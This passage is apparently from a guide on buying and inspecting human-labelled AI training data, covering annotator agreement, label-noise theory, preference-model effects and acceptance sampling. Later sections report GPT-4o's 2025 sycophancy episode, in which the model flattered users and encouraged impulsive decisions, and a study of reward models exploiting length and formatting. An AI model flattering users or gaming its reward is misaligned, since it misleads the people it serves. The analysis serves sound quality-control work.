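A contract that sets only a minimum kappa is risky because equally careful reviewers can get a high kappa on a balanced sample and a low one on a sample where most items have the same label. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement alongside kappa and alpha for this reason. A buyer should also ask how often reviewers agreed on the harmful prompts in the safety set.

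### Agreement is not correctness

Two reviewers who mark all 20,000 safety prompts as harmless agree perfectly and miss every harmful prompt. Klie and colleagues advise against using agreement as the only measure of quality, noting that well-known data sets contain a noticeable share of errors despite high agreement.

Language models could be nearly unanimous about a label and still be a poor guide to what users want, because they may share a bias. In *TaP* (2025), models agreed with each other on more than 90% of 300 sampled preference pairs, while human annotators agreed with each other on nearly 80%. The models also matched the humans well, so their agreement was probably some evidence that their labels were right. But in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared chatbot answers that used their personal history with answers that did not, and a judge model predicted their clear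 preferences only 59.6% of the time. Automatic evaluators also favoured the personalised answers much more often than the users did.

Filtering can also raise agreement without improving the labels. *HelpSteer2* (2024) collected up to five ratings per response, kept the three that agreed most, and removed annotators it did not trust. Kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706. The filtering may well have removed careless work, but the rise in kappa does not prove that it did. If five people choose between A and B by tossing coins, at least three will always match, so keeping three matching votes would give perfect agreement on random labels.

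### How often people agree about preferences

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) warned that its comparisons lacked an unambiguous ground truth, especially when the two outputs were similar. For InstructGPT, an OpenAI model trained on human preferences, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports 72.6% agreement among the labellers who produced the training data and 77.3% among a separate group. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports only about 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and crowd workers, whom Anthropic had not selected for agreement.

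Newer figures vary even more, largely because some teams measure agreement before removing disputed items and others afterwards. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined the individual votes behind MultiPref and HelpSteer2, including pairs that the published HelpSteer2 leaves out. *Omni-Reward* (2025) gives annotators a written criterion for each comparison and reports agreement after removing 15% of samples for lack of consensus.

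| Source | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | MultiPref annotators, before filtering | weighted kappa 0.268 |
| Zhang and colleagues | HelpSteer2 annotators, before filtering | weighted kappa 0.389 |
| Wang and colleagues | HelpSteer3-Preference annotators, after filtering | weighted kappa 0.890 |
| *Omni-Reward* | PhD students, after filtering | alpha 0.701 |
| *TaP* | Human annotators, 300 sampled pairs | nearly 80% raw agreement |
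| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | The same people, three days apart | 68.0% raw agreement |

Wang and colleagues both recruited annotators more strictly and deleted disagreements, and it is unclear how much each contributed to the gap between 0.389 and 0.890. The gap should therefore not be read as progress from one HelpSteer release to the next. A buyer who sees a high kappa should ask what share of the data the vendor removed before calculating it.

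The last row poses the biggest problem for calling a preference label wrong. Ten people repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier answers. They chose the same response 73.9% of the time if they had first called it "much better", but only 58.6% of the time if they had called it "slightly better". The sample is small, and questions about personalised answers may be unusually hard. Still, a reviewer's slight preference is weak evidence that a vendor's label is wrong if the reviewer might reverse it when asked again.

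### What the published noise rates measure

Pan and colleagues use the share of items flagged by their error-finding tool as an estimate of each dataset's noise rate. Their estimates are 3.58% for HelpSteer (the predecessor of HelpSteer2), 38.97% for Anthropic's HH-RLHF, and 47.77% for SHP (the set based on Reddit scores).

The Cleanlab tool compares each label with a classifier's prediction and flags the label if the classifier predicts a different one with high confidence. A flag might mean that the label is wrong, that people disagree about the item, or that the classifier has misclassified it.

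Another reason for doubt is that Pan and colleagues treat each sample as a prompt with one response and a rating, whereas the HH-RLHF annotators only chose the better of two responses. A poor response can still be the better of the two, so a classifier that sees only the chosen response could reject a correct label. The 38.97% figure is close to the 37% disagreement between Anthropic's researchers and crowd workers, but this may be a coincidence.

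A low flag rate is no more reliable than a high one. Pan and colleagues use HelpSteer and two other sets with few flags as reliable stand-ins for ground truth in their experiments. But this kind of tool flags fewer labels when they are easy to predict, even if they are wrong. If a vendor always marked the longer response as better, a classifier could learn that pattern and flag few labels.

### Is disagreement noise or information?

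Disagreement can harm training, which is one reason to remove it. Liu and colleagues at Skywork found that mixing pairs with opposite preferences led preference models to learn irrelevant cues such as text formatting. Models trained on verified data with clear annotation rules did better on all the study's benchmarks.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many recorded preferences may not exist outside the annotation task. They cite research from the 1960s in which people answered the same political questions months apart and gave almost random replies. Annotators, too, may answer because the form requires it, or make up a preference on the spot. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent annotators from a data set of harm ratings, the majority verdict flipped on 18.6% of prompts. If those annotators had no stable view,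 keeping their votes for the sake of diversity would keep noise in the labels.

Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, examined why annotators disagreed and found sensible reasons for most cases. In one example, the prompt was to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. The model introduced itself as a server in one response and showed a command prompt in the other, and both are fair readings of the request. Differences over length contributed to 38% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2, while errors in the responses contributed to 14% and 24%. Preference models trained on majority labels still scored disputed pairs about as decisively as undisputed ones, so the resulting assistant may serve one group's taste as if everyone shared it. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) extends the argument to specialists, so hiring better-qualified annotators may not end the disagreement.

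The two sides are partly discussing different kinds of disagreement. Some disagreements reflect real preferences, such as always preferring short answers, but others may not, such as when an annotator changes their mind after three days. Zhang and colleagues show that disagreements have plausible causes, but not that each annotator would give the same answer again. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that some disagreement is genuine, and that people's choices are probably stable when one response is clearly better. Asking the same annotators again would help separate these cases, though it would not identify annotators who consistently interpret "helpful" differently from one another.

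A contract can leave open whether a split vote reflects values or indecision, because either way the vote is poor evidence that the vendor made a mistake.

### Counting errors only on decidable items

The practical remedy is to calculate the error rate only on decidable items, those on which the reference panel reaches a level of agreement the parties fixed in advance, and to report the share of undecidable items separately. The hate-speech study *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) gives some support for this. An expert who had not seen the crowd's labels agreed with the crowd's majority on 88.3% of 120 items, and on 96.3% of those where the crowd was unanimous. Unanimous panels can still be wrong, and the inspector has to allow for that separately.

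For the preference pairs, assume that 70% are decidable under a rule that all three reviewers must agree. This is a realistic figure. When three people choose between two options, they either all agree or split two to one, and in a split one of the three possible pairs of reviewers agrees. If $A$ is the average agreement between two reviewers, the unanimous share is therefore:

$$u = \frac{3A-1}{2}$$

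Agreement of 80%, about what *TaP* reports, gives 70%. InstructGPT's 72.6% would give only 59%.

In the purchase, 35,000 pairs are then decidable and 15,000 are not. A 4% error rate means 1,400 wrong labels among the 35,000, but it doesn't cover the other 15,000, which the vendor could have labelled at random. The inspector must therefore record every split pair, even when replacing it with another draw, and the buyer may want to cap their share. A very low share can also be a bad sign, because a vendor can achieve it by pairing excellent responses with terrible ones, which leaves the preference model few close decisions to learn from. The buyer should also ask for the individual votes on disputed pairs, which can be used to drop the pairs, as Liu and colleagues might, or to train a model that predicts the spread of opinion, as Zhang and colleagues did.

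Safety prompts need separate figures for each label because the undecidable share can be low overall but high within one label. If only 2% of the 20,000 prompts are undecidable, and half of those 400 are labeled "harmful", they make up a fifth of the 1,000 prompts with that label. The share also depends on subject matter. Annotators in the hate-speech study agreed 56–69% of the time on contested topics and more than 90% of the time on clear ones. A buyer who needs a classifier for contested topics should expect a larger undecidable share and may want a "controversial" label for those prompts.

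Demonstrations are delivered without labels, so reviewers need a specific yes-or-no question, such as whether the response states a falsehood or ignores a requested format. The implied label is always "acceptable", which is wrong if the panel agrees that the response breaks the rule. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), people who checked chatbot responses against written descriptions of violations agreed on 88.9% of 90 comparisons, with a kappa of 0.76. By the formula above, three such reviewers would be unanimous on about 83% of items, or roughly 8,300 of the 10,000 demonstrations. The inspector should apply the formula and report the result separately for each rule. If reviewers are unanimous on 95% of items for each of ten rules, and disagreements on one rule are independent of those on the others, they will be unanimous on all ten for only about 60% of the demonstrations.

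## Choosing how much label error to allow

A requirement that defines a label error also needs a maximum error rate, such as 2% or 5%. Learning theorists have studied wrong labels since the 1980s, but their results do not point to a single limit. With enough data, a learner can tolerate 40% wrong labels if the errors are random, but if an adversary chooses them, a 5% error rate is enough to rule out any guarantee of 95% accuracy. A sensible limit therefore depends on where the errors fall.

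The table gives the theoretical limits for four kinds of error. An error rate is tolerable if some learner, given enough data, can still reach the required accuracy.

| How the errors arise | Tolerable rate | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Every label has the same chance of being wrong | Anything below 50% | Errors are independent of each other |
| The chance depends on the correct label | The two rates must add up to less than 100% | The trainer knows both rates and corrects for them |
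| The chance depends on the item | Below 50% on every item | The trainer uses a special loss and a flexible enough model |
| An adversary chooses the errors | For 95% accuracy, always below 4.8%, and certainly tolerable below 1.25% | None about the errors |

### Errors at random

Angluin and Laird (1988) analysed the simplest case in *Learning From Noisy Examples*. They imagined a customs officer who learns to recognise smugglers from past searches, a few of which gave the wrong result. Each label starts out correct and then flips with probability η (eta), which is below one half and the same for every example.

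Write the correct label $y$ as +1 or −1. The average label that the learner sees for such an item is then:

$$(1-\eta)\,y+\eta\,(-y)=(1-2\eta)\,y$$

When a fraction $\eta$ of the labels is wrong, the signal shrinks to $1-2\eta$ times its original size, because each wrong label cancels a right one. The random scatter in an average of $n$ labels shrinks only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so the learner needs roughly $1/(1-2\eta)^2$ times as many labels to make the weaker signal stand out as clearly as before.

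The same factor appears when a learner compares rules. A perfect rule disagrees with the noisy labels at the rate η. A rule that is wrong on a share ε of items disagrees at the rate η + ε(1 − 2η). Without noise, a rule that is wrong 5% of the time disagrees with 5% of the labels, and the perfect rule disagrees with none. With 40% noise, the two rules disagree with 41% and 40% of the labels, and it takes a lot of data to tell them apart.

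| Share of labels flipped | Remaining signal | Data needed | What the purchase's 35,000 decidable pairs are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 1.6 times | 22,400 clean pairs |
| 20% | 0.6 | 2.8 times | 12,600 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 6.3 times | 5,600 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 25 times | 1,400 |

The amount of data needed rises smoothly as label error increases, with no sudden jump that could serve as a natural threshold. The multiples are approximate because the theorems leave out constants, but the growth rate is well established. *Randomized Hypotheses and Minimum Disagreement Hypothesis for Learning with Noise* proves that data growing at this rate is enough, up to logarithmic factors, and that no method can do much better.

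Even when the data contain enough information to identify the right rule, a practical method may not find it. Angluin and Laird's learner picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels, but they proved that finding this rule can be infeasible even when the rules are of a very simple kind. Kearns (1998) later showed in *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning From Statistical Queries* how to adapt many efficient algorithms to random errors. A large neural network has no such guarantee and may memorise the wrong labels.

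### Errors on one label or one kind of item

Annotators may miss harmful prompts more often than they raise false alarms. Natarajan and colleagues studied this class-dependent noise in 2013. Let $\rho_+$ be the chance that a harmful prompt gets the label "harmless", and $\rho_-$ the chance of the opposite mistake. If a prompt has probability $p$ of being harmful, the chance that it carries the label "harmful" is:

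$$\rho_-+(1-\rho_+-\rho_-)\,p$$

The factor $1-\rho_+-\rho_-$ replaces 1 − 2η, so learning remains possible as long as the two rates add up to less than 1. The trainer has to know or estimate both rates, and can then replace the usual loss with a combination of the losses for the delivered label and the opposite label, weighted so that the effects of wrong labels cancel out on average.

Without that correction, a low overall error rate can ruin a classifier. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 harmful prompts in the purchase are labeled "harmless" and every other label is right. Only 3% of the 20,000 labels are wrong, but $\rho_+$ is 60%. Even a plainly harmful prompt then has only a 40% chance of being labeled "harmful". A classifier that learns these chances accurately and flags anything above 50% will flag nothing. If the 600 errors were instead harmless prompts labeled "harmful", $\rho_-$ would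 be about 3%, and the classifier would still work.

The chance of an error can also depend on the individual item. Pan and colleagues argue that this is typical of preference data, because complex or ambiguous prompts draw more disagreement. Angluin and Laird give an example of how it can mislead a learner. Items of kind A make up 10% of the data and have wrong labels 60% of the time, while items of kind B make up the other 90% and have wrong labels 48% of the time. The correct rule therefore disagrees with 49.2% of all labels, which is below half, but a rule that gets every A backwards disagrees with only 47.2%. A learner looking for the best fit will choose the wrong rule, and more data will make it do so more reliably.

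The trouble comes from kind A, where most labels are wrong. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) study preference models that score behaviour in simulators and driving games. They prove that noise does not change which model is best if the error rate is below 50% on every item. The proof requires a symmetric loss, whose penalties for the two possible labels always add up to the same total, and a model flexible enough to agree with all the correct preferences. The guarantee does not cover the cross-entropy loss that developers normally use, because that loss is not symmetric.

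An inspector can estimate the error rate within a category but cannot check the 50% condition item by item, because a delivered file usually has only one label per item.

### Errors that an adversary chooses

Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, took the worst case. With some fixed probability, an adversary who knows the correct rule and the state of the learner replaces an example with anything it likes. To get the error rate down to ε, a learner needs the share of such examples to be below:

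$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}$$

For 90% accuracy the limit is about 9.1%, and for 95% it is about 4.8%.

The reason is that the adversary can make two different truths produce the same data. For example, a training set might have 1,000 genuine harmful prompts, including 100 of an unusual kind A, and 1,000 genuine harmless prompts, including 100 of another kind, B. The adversary adds 100 prompts of kind B labeled "harmful" and 100 of kind A labeled "harmless". Each label now has 100 prompts of each kind, and the data would look the same if B were harmful and A harmless. The learner can only guess which kind is harmful, and a wrong guess misclassifies 10% of each class. The adversary needed 100 fakes in every 1,100 examples, or 9.1%.

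Extra data does not help, because the adversary corrupts the same share of it. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) describes the noise rate as essentially a lower bound on any learner's error rate in several adversarial models. Letting the learner answer at random on the disputed items loosens the limit only about twofold. Kearns and Li show that a learner with enough data and unlimited computing time can still succeed if the noise rate is below ε/4.

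A careless annotator does not behave like this adversary, so the bound is too pessimistic for ordinary mistakes. It is useful to a buyer because it holds even when only the number of errors is known. Deliberately planted items are a separate danger, since there may be too few of them to show up in a random sample.

### What random errors do to a preference model

Preference models rest on the formula in the first section that turns a difference in scores into a probability, known as the Bradley–Terry model. If the true probability that A beats B is $p$, and chance then flips a share η of the labels, the probability in the data becomes:

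$$p_{\text{noisy}}=\eta+(1-2\eta)\,p$$

The preference model learns the score gap that matches this new probability, $\ln\left(p_{\text{noisy}}/(1-p_{\text{noisy}})\right)$. If η is below one half, the better response keeps the higher score, but the gap narrows. The gap of 1.5 in the earlier example becomes 1.3 with 5% of labels flipped and 0.8 with 20%.

Label noise shrinks the learned score gap most when one response is clearly better. A gap of 5.0 falls to 2.8 with 5% noise and to 1.4 with 20%. However obvious the better response is, the learned gap cannot exceed $\ln((1-\eta)/\eta)$, which is 2.9 at 5% noise. This matters in the next stage of training, when the developer usually rewards the language model for high scores and penalises it for drifting from its original behaviour. If a decisive improvement raises the score little more than a modest one, training pushes the model less strongly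 towards the decisive one.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, confirmed the formula in a simulation. (They are not the Wang and colleagues behind HelpSteer3-Preference.) They trained a preference model on noisy labels for one pair whose winner was certain. The learned probability of that winner settled at about 80% when they flipped 20% of the labels and about 60% when they flipped 40%.

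They also proposed a loss that undoes the shrinkage. With $\Delta$ for the score gap in favour of the labelled winner and $a=\eta/(1-\eta)$, it is:

$$-\ln\frac{e^{\Delta}+a}{e^{\Delta}+1}$$

This is the ordinary loss when $a$ is zero, but with a larger $a$, labels that strongly contradict the model have almost no influence. Since trainers cannot observe η directly, Wang and colleagues adjust $a$ by trial and error. They prove that the method also works if the true noise is lower than assumed. Their analysis assumes every pair has a definite winner, so it suits decidable pairs better than pairs on which people genuinely disagree.

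### Experiments with added noise

Researchers have long tested these ideas by corrupting data on purpose. Angluin and Laird mention a 1986 study in which Quinlan separately varied the noise in labels and in item descriptions, and found that wrong labels generally did more harm. In 2024, Gao and colleagues found that language models' performance could be highly sensitive to noise in preference labels, and that the effect varied between data sets.

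Wang and colleagues ran a larger test on two public datasets, one of dialogues and one of summaries. They flipped 0%, 20% or 40% of the labels. In half the runs, they trained a preference model, used it to pick the best of 20 responses from a language model, and had GPT-5 compare the pick with the language model's default response. In the other half, they trained the language model directly on the pairs, using direct preference optimisation (DPO), and compared it with the version before training. The table gives the share of comparisons won with standard training losses.

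| Method, model and data | None flipped | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference model, Llama-3.2-3B, dialogues | 80.0% | 78.3% | 69.7% |
| Preference model, Llama-3.2-3B, summaries | 79.4% | 76.4% | 69.1% |
| Preference model, Qwen-3-1.7B, dialogues | 63.4% | 55.5% | 43.9% |
| Preference model, Qwen-3-1.7B, summaries | 81.3% | 76.2% | 63.3% |
| DPO, Llama-3.2-3B, dialogues | 85.4% | 80.4% | 69.8% |
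| DPO, Llama-3.2-3B, summaries | 72.2% | 64.6% | 56.1% |
| DPO, Qwen-3-1.7B, dialogues | 75.4% | 68.2% | 58.2% |
| DPO, Qwen-3-1.7B, summaries | 73.9% | 65.4% | 54.5% |

Flipping 20% of the labels lowered performance by 1.7 to 8.5 points, and flipping 40% lowered it by 10.3 to 19.5. In the worst case, the preference model's picks had a win rate of 43.9% against the default response. The corrected loss raised that to 58.2%, so the choice of training method can offset part of the damage.

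These results are a poor guide to the difference between 2% and 5% label error, partly because the original sets, shown in the "none flipped" column, already contain wrong labels, as Wang and colleagues point out. If a quarter of the dialogue labels were already wrong, flipping 20% of all the dialogue labels would raise the error rate only from 25% to 35%, since some flips would correct wrong labels. Flipping 40% would raise it to 45%. The table would then show the effect of adding errors to data whose error rate was already far above 5%.

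Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, used cleaner data and raised the noise rate in smaller steps. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on statements about particular behaviours and flipped from 0% to 50% of the labels in steps of five percentage points, averaging ten runs at each level. They compared two behaviours, a desire to remove safety precautions and a willingness to make "acausal trades", meaning bargains between parties who cannot communicate. The model's internal representations of the two sides were further apart for acausal trades, and accuracy on that behaviour held up to a higher noise rate. For safety precautions, accuracy began a roughly steady decline at a much lower noise rate. In simulated data, accuracy also held up to more noise when the training set was larger, as the theory predicts.

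The effect of the noise also depended on the model. A version of Llama already tuned to follow instructions was least affected, and a smaller version was most affected. The same file with a 5% error rate could therefore degrade one buyer's model hardly at all and another's noticeably.

Im and Li expect their results to hold when error rates vary between items, with the average rate in place of a single fixed rate. That is plausible if the error-prone items are otherwise like the rest. The expectation fails in Angluin and Laird's example, where the errors are concentrated in one kind of item.

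### Errors that lean one way

All these experiments flip labels regardless of what the responses contain. Real annotators may have habits, such as favouring long or flattering answers, and their errors then reinforce each other.

Suppose that in 2,500 of the 35,000 decidable pairs the user has made a factual mistake. One response corrects it, the other agrees with the user, and the reference panel always prefers the correction. Suppose also that 5% of the labels in the whole file, or 1,750, are wrong. If the errors are scattered at random, about 125 of them fall on these pairs, and 95% of the pairs' labels still favour the correction. If all 1,750 fall on these pairs, the overall error rate is still 5%, but 70% of the pairs' labels favour agreeing with the user, and the preference model learns to score that response about 0.85 higher.

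Buying more data from the same annotators would not help, because the flattering labels would increase along with the honest ones. The next stage of training can make the problem worse, because a language model trained to get high scores from the preference model will produce more of whatever that model scores too highly. A habit that affected a few thousand labels can then show up in a large share of the language model's answers.

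In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) trained a standard preference model on 40,000 pairs and tested it on comparisons in which the worse response was deliberately longer and better formatted. The model chose correctly only 33.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% on the easy part of the same test. Its scores correlated with response length at 0.488. On a separate set of hard chat comparisons, ten times as much training data raised accuracy only from 37.3% to 38.0%.

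The labels may not be the only cause. Duan and colleagues trained another model on the same data with a method that discourages reliance on many weak cues, and the correlation with length fell to 0.123. In a separate test, they added label noise of 10% to 40%, and their method held up better there too. But they did not compare random errors with the same number of one-sided errors, so their results are consistent with the argument about lean but don't measure its size.

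OpenAI had a public failure of this kind on April 25, 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. In early May, the company wrote that it had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and noted that such ratings can favour more agreeable answers. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

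OpenAI's standard evaluations and its trials with users had looked good. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's launch checks included no specific test for sycophancy. The company's explanation is plausible, although it did not publish an experiment isolating the effect of the ratings.

An ordinary check for wrong labels might have found none, because a thumbs-up accurately records which button the user pressed. Even if thumbs-ups had to be checked as judgments of quality, an inspector who reported only an overall error rate could have missed that the errors all favoured agreeable answers.

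The strength of a label can also matter. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes how the HelpSteer2 team multiplied the training loss by up to three for strong preferences. A wrong "much better" label therefore gets three times the weight of a wrong "slightly better" label, though an inspector would count each as one error.

### A checkable test for lean

A buyer can test for a lean by naming the suspected feature in advance and counting errors in each direction. For length, a clause might read:

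The inspector draws at random from all pairs in which one response is at least 20% longer than the other, until the reference panel has preferred the shorter response in 400 pairs and the longer response in another 400. The inspector then counts the wrong labels in each group. The file fails if the errors favour the longer response so often that a fair coin would produce such a lopsided split less than 5% of the time.

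The comparison with a coin works because the groups are the same size, so if length has no influence on mistakes, each error is equally likely to come from either group. Suppose the inspector finds 32 errors among the pairs where the shorter response was better and 8 among the others. The file fails if 26 or more of the 40 errors favour the longer response, and here 32 do, so it clearly fails. The overall error rate, 40 in 800 pairs or 5%, would not show this pattern.

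A vendor whose labels have no lean fails this test at most 5% of the time. A vendor whose true error rates are 8% in one group and 2% in the other passes less than 5% of the time. The test has little power when errors are rare, and it cannot fail a file with four errors or fewer. The buyer should also keep the list of features short, because a vendor whose labels have no lean would have about a 40% chance of failing at least one of ten independent tests.

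For flattery, the two groups must be defined differently, because no program can reliably detect which response flatters. Reviewers could first identify pairs in which the user's opinion can be checked against facts and only one response endorses it. The panel would then judge which response is better, and the inspector would compare errors in pairs where the panel chose the endorsing response with errors in pairs where it chose the other.

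This test cannot detect a bias that the panel shares with the vendor. If the vendor's labels favor long answers, reviewers who also prefer long answers will approve the resulting mistakes. That is a good reason to choose pairs whose facts the panel can look up, and to cover length and flattery explicitly in the guideline.

### Acceptable and rejectable rates for the purchase

For the purchase, the acceptable rate is 2% and the rejectable rate is 5%, in place of the illustrative 4% and 8% in the first section's clause. Both apply to decidable items. For the 35,000 decidable preference pairs, they have these consequences:

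| | 2% wrong | 5% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Number of wrong labels | 700 | 1,750 |
| Clean pairs the file is worth, if errors are random | about 32,300 | about 28,400 |
| Learned score gap when the true gap is 5.0, if errors are random | 3.6 | 2.8 |
| Size below which a category could have mostly wrong labels | 1,400 pairs | 3,500 pairs |
| Accuracy that no learner can guarantee to exceed, if an adversary chose the errors | 98.0% | 94.7% |

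If the buyer could be sure the errors were random, theory would support a discount better than a rejection. The file with 5% errors is worth less than the file with 2% by about 11% of the original's value, so on $65,000 of human labour a fair discount would be roughly $7,000. It would be hard to justify rejecting a whole delivery over that sum.

The stronger argument for a strict limit is that the buyer does not know where the errors are. At 5% error, wrong labels could outnumber right ones in any category that makes up less than a tenth of the decidable pairs, which could include an important one such as medical questions. At 2%, this could happen only in categories that make up less than 4% of those pairs. The choice of limit is still a judgment about how much risk to accept, and a buyer with a small but critical category should set a separate limit for it.

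A much lower limit would also be hard to verify. In the hate-speech study from the previous section, an expert disagreed with 3.7% of the crowd's unanimous verdicts. If a reference panel makes mistakes at a similar rate, an inspector who finds that 1% or 2% of labels disagree with the panel's may be finding the panel's errors, and has to correct for them.

For the safety prompts, the two rates should apply both to missed harmful prompts and to false alarms, which are harmless prompts labeled "harmful". In an acceptable file, at most 2% of the 1,000 harmful prompts should be labeled "harmless", and 5% is rejectable. The same rates apply to the share of "harmful" labels that are wrong. A 2% limit on errors among the 19,000 harmless prompts would be too loose, because it would allow 380 false alarms, and more than a quarter of the "harmful" labels could then be wrong. For the demonstrations,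 the inspector applies 2% and 5% separately to each written rule, so that a common formatting error cannot hide a smaller number of false statements.

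## Drawing the sample and deciding to accept or reject

An inspector can judge the purchase's 35,000 decidable preference pairs by checking about 308 of them, if the acceptable rate of wrong labels is 2% and the rejectable rate is 5%. The file passes if the panel finds at most 10 wrong labels. A file a hundred times larger would need almost the same sample size. The plan works only if the inspector draws the sample at random and only once.

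### Estimating the error rate

The simplest thing to do with a sample is to estimate the error rate from it. The earlier example had 28 errors in 700 decidable pairs, or 4.0%. Another 700 pairs would give a somewhat different figure, so the inspector should report a range. Klie and colleagues recommend the exact interval that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. For $k$ errors in a sample, its ends $p_L$ and $p_U$ are the error rates at which:

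$$P(X\ge k;\,p_L)=2.5\%,\qquad P(X\le k;\,p_U)=2.5\%$$

If an inspector finds 28 errors in a sample of 700, the 95% confidence interval for the file's error rate runs from 2.7% to 5.7%. An inspector would find 28 or more errors only 2.5% of the time if the true rate were 2.7%, and 28 or fewer only 2.5% of the time if it were 5.7%. Because the interval includes 5%, the inspector can't tell from this sample whether the file meets a 5% limit.

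Many textbooks teach a quicker method, the Wald interval, which extends about two standard errors on either side of the sample's error rate. Klie and colleagues advise against it because it performs badly near 0%, where label error rates should be. If a sample of 100 labels contains no errors, the Wald interval runs from 0% to 0%, even though the rest of the file may contain errors.

For a sample with no errors there is a handy shortcut, the rule of three. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) gives its exact form. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is at most $\varepsilon$, the inspector needs $n$ clean items such that:

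$$(1-\varepsilon)^n\le 0.05,\qquad\text{or roughly}\qquad n\approx\frac{3}{\varepsilon}$$

A sample of 149 labels with no errors supports a 2% limit on the error rate, and a sample of 299 supports 1%. For *Guardian-as-an-Advisor*, one reviewer approved all 128 items in the sample, which supports a limit of about 2.3%.

### Why a percentage of the file is the wrong sample size

People often specify a sample as a share of the data, but precision depends mostly on the number of items checked. *Governance by Evidence* (2025), which had people check 1,000 papers from a collection of 19,405, gives the usual approximation for the 95% margin of error:

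$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}\,\sqrt{\frac{N-n}{N-1}}$$

The size of the whole set, $N$, appears only in the last factor, which stays close to 1 unless the sample is a large part of the set. For a true error rate of 4%, the margins in percentage points are:

| Size of the set | Inspector checks 1,000 items | Inspector checks 1% of the set |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | ±1.1 | ±5.4 |
| 35,000 | ±1.2 | ±2.0 |
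| 35 million | ±1.2 | ±0.06 |

Percentage rules are still common. *Aegis2.0* (2025) had project leads recheck at least 15% of its safety data. The data usually came in sets of 2,000 to 4,000 prompts, so the rule gave fairly large samples of 300 to 600. *MultiWorldBench* (2026) inspected 20% of each batch and had a different annotator relabel the whole batch if more than 10% of the inspected labels were wrong. Under that rule, a batch with 15% wrong labels would avoid relabelling 38% of the time if it had 100 labels, but about 2% of the time if it had 1,000.

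A fixed sample size can also be a poor fit for the decision. *MedHal* (2025) uses the standard 385 items, which gives a margin of 5 points when half the items are wrong. At a 4% error rate the margin narrows to about 2 points, which is still wide for a buyer who has to tell 2% from 5%.

### Acceptance sampling

A buyer deciding whether to pay doesn't need a precise estimate. Acceptance sampling answers only the question of whether the file passes. The inspector checks $n$ items and accepts the file if at most $c$ are wrong. With $p_a$ and $p_r$ for the acceptable and rejectable rates, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for the producer's and consumer's risks, the plan must satisfy two conditions:

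$$P(X\le c;\,n,\,p_a)\ge 1-\alpha,\qquad P(X\le c;\,n,\,p_r)\le\beta$$

The first condition protects the vendor of a good file and the second protects the buyer from a bad one. The probability of finding at most $c$ errors comes from the binomial formula:

$$P(X\le c;\,n,\,p)=\sum_{d=0}^{c}\frac{n!}{d!\,(n-d)!}\,p^d(1-p)^{n-d}$$

This formula treats the file as very large. If the sample is more than about a tenth of the file, the inspector should use the hypergeometric distribution, which accounts for drawing each item only once.

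A plan can meet one condition and fall far short of the other. NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve*, a page in the US standards agency's statistics handbook, works through a plan that checks 52 items and allows up to 3 errors. The plan passes a batch with 2% errors 98% of the time, which is good for the vendor, but it also passes a batch with 5% errors 74% of the time.

For the purchase, the producer's risk is 5% and the consumer's risk is 10%. The inspector tries each cut-off in turn, starting from zero. For each cut-off, the vendor's condition sets a maximum sample size, because a larger sample contains more errors even when the file is good. The buyer's condition sets a minimum sample size.

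| Errors allowed | Largest sample that protects the vendor | Smallest sample that protects the buyer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 45 |
| 5 | 131 | 184 |
| 9 | 273 | 282 |
| 10 | 310 | 306 |

The lowest cut-off that can meet both conditions is ten, which works with any sample of 306 to 310 decidable pairs. This plan uses 308. Since about 70% of pairs are decidable, the inspector will have to draw about 440 to get 308 decidable ones, though anywhere from 410 to 470 would be normal. Three reviewers judging every pair drawn would make about 1,320 judgments. At $1.30 each, the earlier estimate for ordinary annotators, that costs about $1,700, and trained reviewers would cost more.

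The plan passes files at these rates:

| True error rate among decidable pairs | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 1% | over 99.9% |
| 2% | 95% |
| 3% | 68% |
| 4% | 31% |
| 5% | 9% |
| 6% | 2% |

A vendor who wants to be reasonably sure of payment has to aim for a 2% error rate, because a file with a 3% error rate fails about a third of the time. A pass is also weak evidence about the exact rate. A file with 10 errors in the sample passes, but the exact confidence interval for its error rate runs from 1.6% to 5.9%.

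The consumer's risk is the chance that a bad file will be accepted, which is easy to confuse with the chance that an accepted file is bad. The latter also depends on how many vendors deliver bad files. If half of vendors deliver files with 2% errors and the other half deliver bad files, with 5% errors, about 9% of accepted files will be bad. If nine in ten vendors deliver bad files, the share is 47%.

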